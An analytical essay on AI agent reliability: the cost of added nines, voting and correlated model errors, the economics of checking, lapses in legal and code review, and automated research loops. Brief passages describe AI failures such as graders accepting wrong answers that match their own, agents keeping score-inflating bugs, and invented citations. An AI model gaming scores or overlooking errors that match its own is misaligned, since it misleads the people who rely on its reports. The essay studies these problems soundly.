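But the company changed how it estimates the human rate in between, and Waymo (2026) points out that its cars have moved into more complex places, such as airports. Other drivers also cause many of the remaining crashes, and even a perfect driver would sometimes be hit from behind. In *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

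Self-driving therefore supports Karpathy's distrust of demonstrations better than it supports his rule that each nine takes the same amount of work. The public crash data begin only once the cars were good enough to drive without a human driver, and nobody has published how much work each earlier nine took. The delay from demonstration to product is equally consistent with the work per nine staying constant and with it rising.

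### Why software may get its nines sooner

A coding agent can usually run its tests and discard a bad change, but a self-driving car can't undo hitting a cyclist. Developers can also let software fail thousands of times in private. Karpathy agreed with Patel that software is far easier to change than anything in the physical world, and that running another copy of a model costs much less than building another car.

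Some of the delay in self-driving had little to do with reliability. Officials in some large American cities are still reluctant to allow Waymo's cars because they worry about disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs. Those concerns wouldn't stop an AI company from using agents in its own research.

Patel also suggested that self-driving took so long because engineers had to build perception and common sense from scratch, whereas today's models already have them. Karpathy was less sure, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps that need filling. He added that a mistake in production software can do as much harm as a car crash, for example by exposing the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

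Speed makes this worse. Patel put the human rate at about one driving mistake every seven years. Suppose a coding agent makes catastrophic mistakes at the same rate, one for every seven years' worth of human work. A thousand such agents, each working ten times as fast as a person, would together make one about every six hours. A company that replaces people with many fast agents therefore needs more nines of reliability per task just to keep the number of catastrophic mistakes per year the same.

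Karpathy also suspects that Waymo relies on remote staff more than passengers realise, though he said he didn't know the details of its system. If so, part of the cars' reliability comes from people. Waymo also limits where it drives, and its crash comparison leaves out motorways and includes almost no snow. Asking for help and declining difficult jobs are much easier ways to add a nine of reliability than improving the driving system, and an AI company can use both.

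### Buying nines with computing

Developers can also try to reduce errors by training larger models or letting them reason for longer. Suppose the error rate falls as a power of the computing used, C:

error rate = c × C^(−α)

where c is a constant and α measures how quickly extra computing helps. Each nine then multiplies the computing needed by

10^(1/α)

Each extra nine of reliability takes 10 times as much computing as the last if α is 1, 100 times as much if α is 0.5, and 10,000 times as much if α is 0.25.

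Under this formula, each nine takes far more computing than the last, contrary to Karpathy's rule. But each nine can still take the same amount of time if developers' computing grows exponentially. Patel expected the data centres now being built to multiply the world's AI computing by ten within a year or two. At that pace, a nine would take one or two years if α is 1, and two to four years if α is 0.5.

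The delay between models reaching a given time horizon at a 50% success rate and reaching it at higher success rates can therefore stay steady even if each extra nine of reliability costs more than the last. The delay would lengthen if spending on computing stopped growing, unless better methods made up the difference.

The formula also assumes that enough computing can remove any error. But more computing can't supply a fact that the model was never given, such as a customer's unwritten policy, so errors of that kind would remain however much computing was used.

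### Proving that a nine is there

A customer who needs 99.9% reliability has to know that the system has reached it. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p once this chance drops to 5%, which for small p takes about

n = 3/p

runs. If one run fails, the evaluator needs about 4.75/p runs in total.

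| Success rate to be shown | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 475 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,500 |

Each additional nine of reliability requires a test ten times larger, even if it took no more work to achieve than the last. An agent that succeeds on exactly 99.9% of runs would complete 3,000 runs without a failure only 5% of the time. To pass that 3,000-run test 90% of the time, it would have to fail less than once in 28,000 runs, which is well above 99.99% reliability.

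The runs also have to resemble the actual work. An evaluator could get 3,000 runs by repeating the 26 usable airline tasks of τ-bench about 115 times each, but would learn very little about a 27th kind of request. If a person needs half an hour to check each result, checking 3,000 different tasks takes 1,500 hours, or most of a working year.

Widespread use can supply the runs needed to measure a low failure rate. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, but Clubic reports that the company still doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Even 271 million miles without one kind of crash would show only that it happens less than once in 90 million miles. A popular chatbot could collect far more runs than that, but its developer would have to identify which answers were wrong.

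Wrong answer keys limit how accurately a benchmark can measure reliability. If 1% of the keys are wrong, a perfect agent scores about 99%, because its correct answers to those questions are marked as failures. An agent with a true success rate of 99% scores about 98%, and one with 99.9% scores about 98.9%. The second agent fails a tenth as often as the first, but its measured failure rate is about half as high. An agent that scores well above 99% must be reproducing some of the wrong keys, perhaps because it has seen them before.

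Evaluators can reduce this problem with little work by rechecking only the questions on which the agent and the answer key disagree. If 1% of the key's answers were wrong and the agent were 99.9% reliable, they would need to recheck about 33 of 3,000 questions. This won't catch questions on which the agent and the key give the same wrong answer. It also doesn't work for tasks with no agreed right answer, where two experts may disagree more often than the agent fails.

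### Voting between attempts

The main alternative to paying for a better model is to run the same model several times and take the most common answer. If three independent attempts each have a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. With five attempts it is right 99.1% of the time, and with nine, 99.9%. Each additional nine of reliability takes about four more attempts, so Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work is roughly correct for voting when errors are independent.

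Failures that all attempts share spoil this. Suppose the agent still succeeds on 90% of attempts overall, but there are 2% of tasks on which it always fails, and its errors on the rest are independent:

| Attempts | Majority right, all errors independent | Majority right, 2% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 98.0% |

Voting across repeated attempts would make agent A very reliable because its failures are random. It would not help agent B, which repeats its failures and cannot get above 98% however many attempts it makes.

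### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When earlier researchers asked a single model for the whole list of moves, its success rate fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

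Meyerson and colleagues used fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the position after it. The software repeated the call for each move until one answer had come back three more times than any other, then passed that answer on to the next move's calls.

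Suppose each call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. An answer that has to lead by k votes is then right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the software keeps calling the model until one answer leads by a set number of votes, each extra vote of required lead multiplies the odds of a wrong choice by (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that a single call is correct. At p = 90%, a lead of three gives 99.86% reliability after fewer than four calls on average. This is nearly as reliable as the nine-way majority and takes fewer than half the calls, because the software stops early when the calls agree. Cutting the error rate by another factor of ten takes about 1.3 more calls on average at p = 90%, and about 28 more at p = 60%. When p is below 50%, voting can make the result worse.

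If a model answers each move repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes, the lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per move, which gives the whole run a 99.9% chance of success.

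The system solved the puzzle without an error. In most cases the first three votes settled the move, although one move took 18 rounds for no apparent reason. Errors in individual votes were not completely independent. In early tests on 10,000 random moves, two runs never got the same move wrong. But over the full puzzle, when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than chance would predict. Such answers often came from runs in which the model's reasoning had gone wrong, so the researchers discarded them, which removed many of the shared mistakes.

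The puzzle suits this method unusually well:

- The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model had to follow instructions but never had to find a plan.
- Each move depends only on the present position and the previous move, so a call needs very little information.
- Every position has one right answer, and software can count identical answers as votes.
- All the moves are about equally hard.
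- The right moves are known in advance, so the researchers could measure the error rate and choose the size of the lead before the expensive run.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan over a very long sequence of steps, and they leave the harder problem of making the plan to future work. In early experiments where agents also split up the task, they did well at multiplying large numbers, another problem with exact answers.

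Splitting the task finely matters because long answers rarely match. By the paper's formula, a model that is right on 90% of steps costs about 2.6 times as much per step if each call covers ten steps instead of one, and more than 30,000 times as much if it covers 100. A vote that counts exact matches would fail for programming, because two equally good programs can have hardly a line in common. Someone would have to test the programs, or use another model to judge which ones do the same thing, and that model makes mistakes too.

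### When different models make the same mistake

Using models from several companies could make errors more independent, but the benefit is limited because different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

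Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but voting among them will catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

Faulty answer keys may explain some of the tendency for more accurate models to share more errors. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the test counts this as a shared error. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence that models share errors than that they share more of them as they improve.

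In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. A vote among them could therefore have been right on at most about 98.7% of the test, which is less than two nines (99%). The models are now old and some of the 160 answer keys may be wrong, so the share of questions that every model misses may be lower today.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found a much larger loss of accuracy from majority voting. The majority answer from 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

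Giving weak models as many votes as strong ones probably explains part of the poor result. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. So if these models were anywhere near that accurate, shared mistakes must account for most of the shortfall. A lawyer who could recognise the right answer would do far better choosing from the 15 models' answers than a vote does.

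Shared errors also weaken review by a second model. When Kim and colleagues used strong models to grade weaker ones, the strong models gave scores that were too high because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The scores were often especially inflated when both models came from the same company.

### When nines are cheap

Repeated attempts can bring an agent close to perfect reliability if a reliable test picks out the correct results, even when a majority vote can't. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task, and its wrong attempts all give the same answer. The majority of nine attempts would be right only 10% of the time, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of the nine would pass a test that recognises a correct result. This is why agents have made so much progress on software that is easy to check.

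Without such a test, each extra nine of reliability is cheap only if the right answer is the most common one and the errors are mostly random. Before paying for more attempts, a developer can check how random the errors are by running each task several times and counting the tasks that fail every time. For example, GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, so rerunning it would not have helped on those, even with a perfect test.

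When failures repeat, the work needed to add the next nine of reliability depends on their cause. If the agent lacks a document or misreads a company's refund policy, somebody can supply the document or rewrite the policy in an afternoon. If the failures have hundreds of rare, unrelated causes, engineers have to find and fix them one at a time, as they did in self-driving. A cause that produces one failure in 10,000 runs takes 10,000 runs on average to show up once, and finding it takes longer if nobody notices that failure.

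## Where near-perfect reliability is required before work can be automated

A firm gains by leaving a task to an AI system unattended if the expected loss from failures is smaller than the saving. Let h be the cost of having a person do the task, a the cost of having the AI do it, p the AI's success rate, and L the average loss from a failure. The firm gains if

(1 − p) × L < h − a

so the AI needs a success rate above

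1 − (h − a)/L

If a person costs $50 per task and the AI costs $1, the firm saves $49 each time it uses the AI. To break even, the AI must be about 95.1% reliable if a failure costs $1,000, and about 99.95% reliable if a failure costs $100,000. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds one nine to the required reliability. But if a failure is obvious and harmless, and the firm only has to pay a person $50 to do the task, the AI is worth using at any success rate above 2%.

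People make mistakes too, which lowers the bar. If a person fails with probability q, the AI needs a success rate above

1 − q − (h − a)/L

| Loss from a failure | Reliability needed if people never fail | Reliability needed if people fail 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 51% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| $10,000 | 99.51% | 98.51% |
| $100,000 | 99.951% | 98.951% |
| $1,000,000 | 99.9951% | 98.9951% |

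The reliability an AI needs before it can replace a person depends almost entirely on the human error rate where failures do serious harm, but hardly at all where they do little. An AI that costs less than the person it replaces never has to be more reliable than that person, however serious the failures, provided its failures do no more harm than the person's. Near-perfect reliability is therefore necessary only where failures do serious harm and people are already nearly perfect, as in driving.

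An AI's failures may well do more harm than a person's, though. A clerk who misreads a refund policy affects the customers he serves that day, while an agent can make the same mistake with thousands of customers before anyone notices. If an AI failure costs ten times as much as a human one and both are very expensive, the AI can fail no more than about a tenth as often.

Because L is an average, a few disasters can account for most of it. Suppose 99 out of 100 failures cost $50 each and the other costs $100,000. The average is about $1,050, so the AI has to be 95.3% reliable. Blocking the one action that causes the disaster, for example by taking away the agent's permission to delete records, can be much easier than cutting the AI's failure rate tenfold. If the firm can block it, the average loss falls to $50 and the required reliability to 2%.

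### When checking uses up the saving

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of checking, was the most common concern about AI. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on what it costs and how many failures it catches. Suppose a check costs c and catches a share d of failures, and a person then redoes the failed tasks correctly. If the checker never rejects good work, the average cost per task is

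a + c + (1 − p) × (d × h + (1 − d) × L)

If an AI succeeds at a task 90% of the time and each failure costs $1,000, running it unchecked costs an average of $101 per task, including losses. That is about twice the $50 cost of a person who never fails. A $10 check that catches 90% of failures lowers the AI's average cost to $25.50. If the check cost $34.50, the AI would cost as much as the person, and if it cost $40, the person would be cheaper.

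When failures are very expensive, even a cheap check has to catch nearly all of them. If a failure costs $100,000, a $10 check must catch 99.7% of the AI's failures for the firm to save anything. Even if the AI succeeds 99% of the time, the check must still catch 96% of its failures. Checking therefore shifts much of the need for reliability from the AI to the checker.

Checking gets much cheaper if the agent has good discrimination, meaning that its confidence shows which outputs are likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, where a failure costs $1,000 and a check costs $40, checking every output is too expensive. If the agent flags 15% of its outputs as doubtful, and these include 90% of its failures, having staff check only the flagged outputs brings the average cost to about $30 per task. Since checking costs almost as much as doing the task, the firm can save even more by giving the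 flagged tasks straight to a person, which brings the average to $18.50. If the agent flagged 15% of its outputs at random, giving those tasks to a person would result in an average cost of $93.50.

An agent needs a discrimination score of roughly 0.92 to flag failures that well. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on τ-bench. At that score, a threshold that catches 80% of the failures might also catch 36% of the successes. If a person handled all the flagged tasks, the average cost would rise to about $41, and the firm would save $9 per task instead of $31.50. Better discrimination could be worth as much to this firm as a large rise in the success rate.

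### Why a cheap task can need an expensive standard

The loss from a failure is often much larger than the value of the task itself. The economist Michael Kremer built a model around this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, output is proportional to the product of the quality of every step:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is between 0 and 1, and Y is output as a share of its maximum. Sceptics apply the same multiplication to an agent's errors over a long task, but here different people and machines can do the steps.

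Suppose a product worth $10,000 takes ten steps, and people do each with a quality of 0.99. Its expected value is $9,044. If the firm gives one step to an AI with a quality of 0.90, the expected value falls by $822, even if a person would have done that step for $50.

If the other nine steps had a quality of only 0.90, the same change would cost $349. A weak step costs more when the rest of the process is better. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's related point that making one link more reliable raises the value of improving all the others. So if AI becomes excellent at most of a job, the firm has more reason to be strict about the remaining steps.

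Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this model to AI and find that automating one task lets workers spend more time on the others and do them better. For example, a worker might divide her day between two tasks, with the quality of each equal to the share of the day she spends on it. Output is the product of the two qualities, so half a day on each gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If AI does the first task, she can spend all day on the second and raise its quality to 1, so output equals the quality of the AI's work. An AI with a quality of 0.3 would therefore raise output from 0.25 to 0.3, even though it does the first task worse than she did.

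The reliability required to automate a task can therefore be lower than the worker's own if her lack of time is holding up the remaining task, but not if that task depends on something else, such as a regulator's decision.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, so the firm may have to automate several at once to gain anything. They also conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, because the tasks workers still do become more valuable. Measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI usually add up the tasks that AI can do, and they think this overstates how many workers AI will displace when the tasks depend on one another.

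### What partial automation is worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a related model in which a shortage of one task, rather than its poor quality, holds back the rest. A version with a separate weight αᵢ for each task is

Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, which makes every task essential. Even an infinite amount of some tasks then leaves total output finite.

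For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and there are ten equally important tasks. If AI makes five of them unlimited and free while people do as much of the others as before, output only doubles. If it does the same for nine, output rises tenfold, and automating the tenth removes the limit.

A firm in this model switches a task to a machine when

ψₖ/r ≥ ψₗ/w

where ψₖ and ψₗ are the output of one unit of machinery and one unit of labour, r is the cost of the machinery and w is the wage. At the moment of switching, the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. By analogy, an agent that has only just become reliable enough to replace a person may have little effect at first, even if its successors have a large one.

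The model doesn't include mistakes that nobody notices. It treats a machine that fails half the time as half as productive. It can therefore show how much the remaining human tasks limit output, but not how reliable AI must be to take them over, which Kremer's model explains better.

In Jones and Tonetti's most extreme simulation, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite only around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The paper is preliminary, and they call the simulations speculative. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects much faster growth because of earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti assume. They disagree largely about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, which the equation can't determine.

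### Redesigning work around the weak step

Firms can change the process that both models treat as fixed, by giving the weak step to more people, merging it with another step, or dropping it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, shows that tasks AI can't do hold back output less when workers move to them quickly. In the example with ten tasks, output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold if all the workers from the other nine could do the tenth. Moving workers this way is easy if the remaining task is clerical, but very hard if it is surgery.

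Firms may also give AI a step that a person does better. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several neighbouring steps as one "chain". Suppose a person is better than AI at the second of three steps, but would need 20 minutes to understand the AI's work on the first before spending five minutes on the second. It may be cheaper to let AI do all three and check the final result. Their data fit this account, since AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones.

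Redesign has limits, however, because the cases left for people may be the hardest. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the exceptions cost more than average to handle. If AI handles 90% of cases but the other 10% already took up half of the staff's time, the firm saves at most half of its labour. To estimate the saving, the firm has to measure the hours spent on each type of case.

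### Invented citations in court

A careful firm would follow the decision rule, but lawyers have often skipped checks that were clearly worthwhile. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about filings with content that AI made up, usually citations of cases that don't exist. With a few exceptions, it includes a filing only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such content. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

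The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which ended in the $5,000 fine that Kalai and Vempala mention. The lawyers had cited at least six invented decisions. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them partly because they stood by the false material.

In a later and far more costly case, described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a trademark lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations, his client lost the case by default, and the court ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

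Finding an invented case takes very little work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that compare citations with real court records. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and looking up a citation takes a minute, each lookup costs $5. If filing an invented citation costs $5,000, checking is worthwhile when more than one citation in 1,000 is false. Nearly one in four citations in the trademark brief was false.

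Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. Invented citations accounted for 53%, false quotations for 20%, and misrepresentations of real cases for 26%. A search can expose an invented case or a false quotation, but a misrepresentation takes longer to find because somebody has to read the decision.

Most of the people in these cases represented themselves, according to Hicks, and LawDistrict puts their share at 60% in the United States. Many of them may not have known that AI invents cases, but this can't explain why professional lawyers also failed to check.

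The errors haven't kept lawyers from using AI. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's worry that unreliability will make adoption more dangerous without necessarily slowing it.

The problem now seems to be shrinking. Robert reports that the number of filings with hallucinations fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Another 117 were recorded in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth, though some cases may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. He also doubts that there are "that many cases, all things considered". The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many filings used AI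 or how many errors the courts missed.

Scientific publishing gives a better estimate of how many errors go uncaught. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these, although references are among the easiest parts of a paper to check.

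Newer models may make it less important to check for invented references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature, in which the newest models invented almost no references, or none. The analysis has not been peer-reviewed, and people still use older models.

### A company that doubled its code changes

Software is a useful comparison because firms can undo many mistakes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it goes in.

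| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and by the end AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI, with a main estimate of a 1.46-fold gain, based on comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month. The pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

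The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. He et al. also call the merge rate "essentially flat", although the share that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. They found no sudden drop in quality but warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

Checking didn't use up the saving, mainly because people checked a smaller share of the work. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so their number must have grown about ninefold. People still did more reviewing in total, and each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests.

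This is good evidence that, at least in software, AI can save people time even if they don't check everything. The company relied on AI reviewers and later corrections to deal with many of the errors. The same approach would be much riskier for a bank's payment system, where a mistake can move money before anyone reverses the code.

The result is probably close to the best case, because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and many of its programs were new. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The study could not separate the effect of the code's age from that of the more modern technology used in newer code.

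### Whether people catch AI's mistakes

Other studies also find that people often don't review AI's code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote together with AI also closed without an explicit review.

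*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use got a human review, and those with such signs were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get one. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably caused most of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

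When people review AI-written code, they don't seem to approve it more readily than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds was about the same, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

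These figures measure how often people check the work and how long they take, but not what share of the errors they find. A firm could measure that share by planting known errors in the outputs and counting how many its reviewers report. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and reviewers catch nine in ten of its failures, 99% of the finished work is right. If reviewers approve most things without reading them and catch only one in ten failures, 91% is right, which is barely better than the 90% the firm would get without review.

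## How much error AI research can absorb

AI research can absorb many failed experiments but far fewer false results that researchers believe. How far unreliable agents can speed it up therefore depends on how quickly, cheaply and dependably someone can tell a good result from a bad one. This varies a lot between the stages of the work:

| Stage | When a mistake usually shows | What it has cost by then |
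|---|---|---|
| Proposing an idea | When somebody tests it | One experiment |
| Writing code | Within seconds if the program crashes, perhaps never if it runs but computes the wrong thing | Almost nothing, or every result that relied on the code |
| Running a small experiment | Within minutes or hours, if someone repeats it | Another run |
| Reading the results | When a later experiment contradicts the conclusion | All the work built on it in the meantime |
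| Choosing a direction | After months, if ever, because nobody sees what the alternative would have produced | Months of staff time and computing |
| Launching a large training run | Sometimes during the run, sometimes only at the end | Up to the whole run, which GovAI says can take three months or more |

An agent that is bad at proposing ideas can still be useful if its ideas are easy to test. Mistakes in interpreting results or choosing research directions are harder to absorb, which is why sceptics expect people to keep doing that work. However, GovAI cites evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

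### When a failure costs only another try

Suppose an agent succeeds at each attempt with probability p, and a perfect checker recognises every success. If an attempt costs a and a check costs c, the average cost of a success is

(a + c) / p

An agent with a 10% success rate needs ten attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt costs $5 and each check costs $1, a success costs $60, which is very little for a useful research result. When checks cost this little, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% halves the cost of a success, but making an already reliable agent more reliable is worth almost nothing, since going from 90% to 99% cuts the cost by only 9%. If each check instead takes $100 of a researcher's time, a success at the 10% rate costs $1,050.

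Karpathy's "autoresearch" project is a real example of research in which results are quick to check. As VentureBeat describes it, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't trained on. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. That is one success in 35 tries, or about three hours of training per improvement. The 20 changes together cut the training time of a larger but still small model by 11%.

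A success rate below 3% was therefore enough, but an easy check can't help if the agent never produces a good idea. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, a 2025 paper, found that idea generation can be the bottleneck outside the areas where such systems have done best. Its system got better results by researching the problem before writing code.

### How AlphaEvolve works

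AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, shows how far cheap checks can take unreliable models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which runs any new version and gives it a score.
2. The software picks an earlier program from a database and puts it in a prompt, along with other programs that did well and their scores.
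3. Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many suggestions, and a stronger model supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The software runs each new program on small tests, and moves on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
5. It stores the program with its score and returns to the second step.

The loop can test thousands of suggestions, using about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each one. Most of the suggestions can be wrong, because those that score badly have little influence on later attempts.

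AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method of the previous 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and a faster kernel (a small program for a core calculation) that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It reduced the time spent on such kernels from months of engineers' work to days.

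These results depend on an automatic evaluator that is hard to fool. Software can check exactly whether a method for multiplying matrices works. For the Google systems, engineers also set up the problems so that most mistakes would do little harm. The job-assignment rule only ranked machines that could already run the job, so a bad rule would waste capacity without breaking anything. In the kernel, AlphaEvolve could change how the software divided up a calculation but not the calculation itself. When it edited lower-level code directly, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct.

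Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's need for an automatic evaluator its main limitation. In 2025 they also described the gains to its own development as "moderate", with each round of improvement taking months. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Training speed is easy to measure, so this result doesn't show that AlphaEvolve works where good scores are hard to define.

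### When bad ideas pass the test

Most research tests pass some bad ideas and reject some good ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 ideas, of which 5% are good, and a test passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. Forty good ideas and about 48 bad ones pass, so only 46% of the accepted ideas are good. If a later project relies on three accepted ideas, the chance that all three are good is about 10%.

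An idea that passes the test is much more likely to work when good ideas are common. If half of all ideas work, 94% of those that pass do, compared with only 14% if one idea in 100 works. The same test is therefore more useful with a better agent, because more of its ideas work to begin with.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same problem in programming. They let models retry until their code passed standard tests, then tested the passing code much more thoroughly. Weaker models produced more code that passed the standard tests but was wrong. Some couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried. If accepting wrong code did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a solution that finally passes is more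 likely to be wrong.

The models in that study are old, and newer ones should produce fewer wrong programs. But the limit comes from the tests, and retrying can't remove it.

However, researchers can repeat a test. In the example with 1,000 ideas, suppose the 88 that passed go through a second test with the same error rates and independent errors. About 32 good ideas and two bad ones remain, so 93% are good, and the chance that three accepted ideas are all good rises from 10% to 81%. The second round adds about 9% to the number of tests, but the two tests together reject 18 of the original 50 good ideas.

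Karpathy's use of a larger model was a second test of this kind. If the five-minute test had passed 5% of useless changes, 700 tries would have produced about 34 false improvements, more than the 20 he reported. Even so, adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session did not reappear in the next. The 11% gain shows that the changes helped together, but a few of the 20 may do nothing.

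### Mistakes that survive a second test

Repeating a test doesn't remove errors caused by a flaw in the test. Suppose half of the false passes come from a flaw that lets the same bad ideas through every time. After the second round, only about 57% of the accepted ideas are good, instead of 93%, and more rounds would help very little.

Some of these flaws are silent bugs. If test questions leak into a model's training data, the program runs normally and the score goes up. An agent that keeps whatever scores highest will keep the bug and may then build on it. Other bugs make a good idea look bad, so researchers abandon it without learning that it was good. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that, in its experiments with repeated attempts, ordinary software tests passed some incorrect code and failed some correct code.

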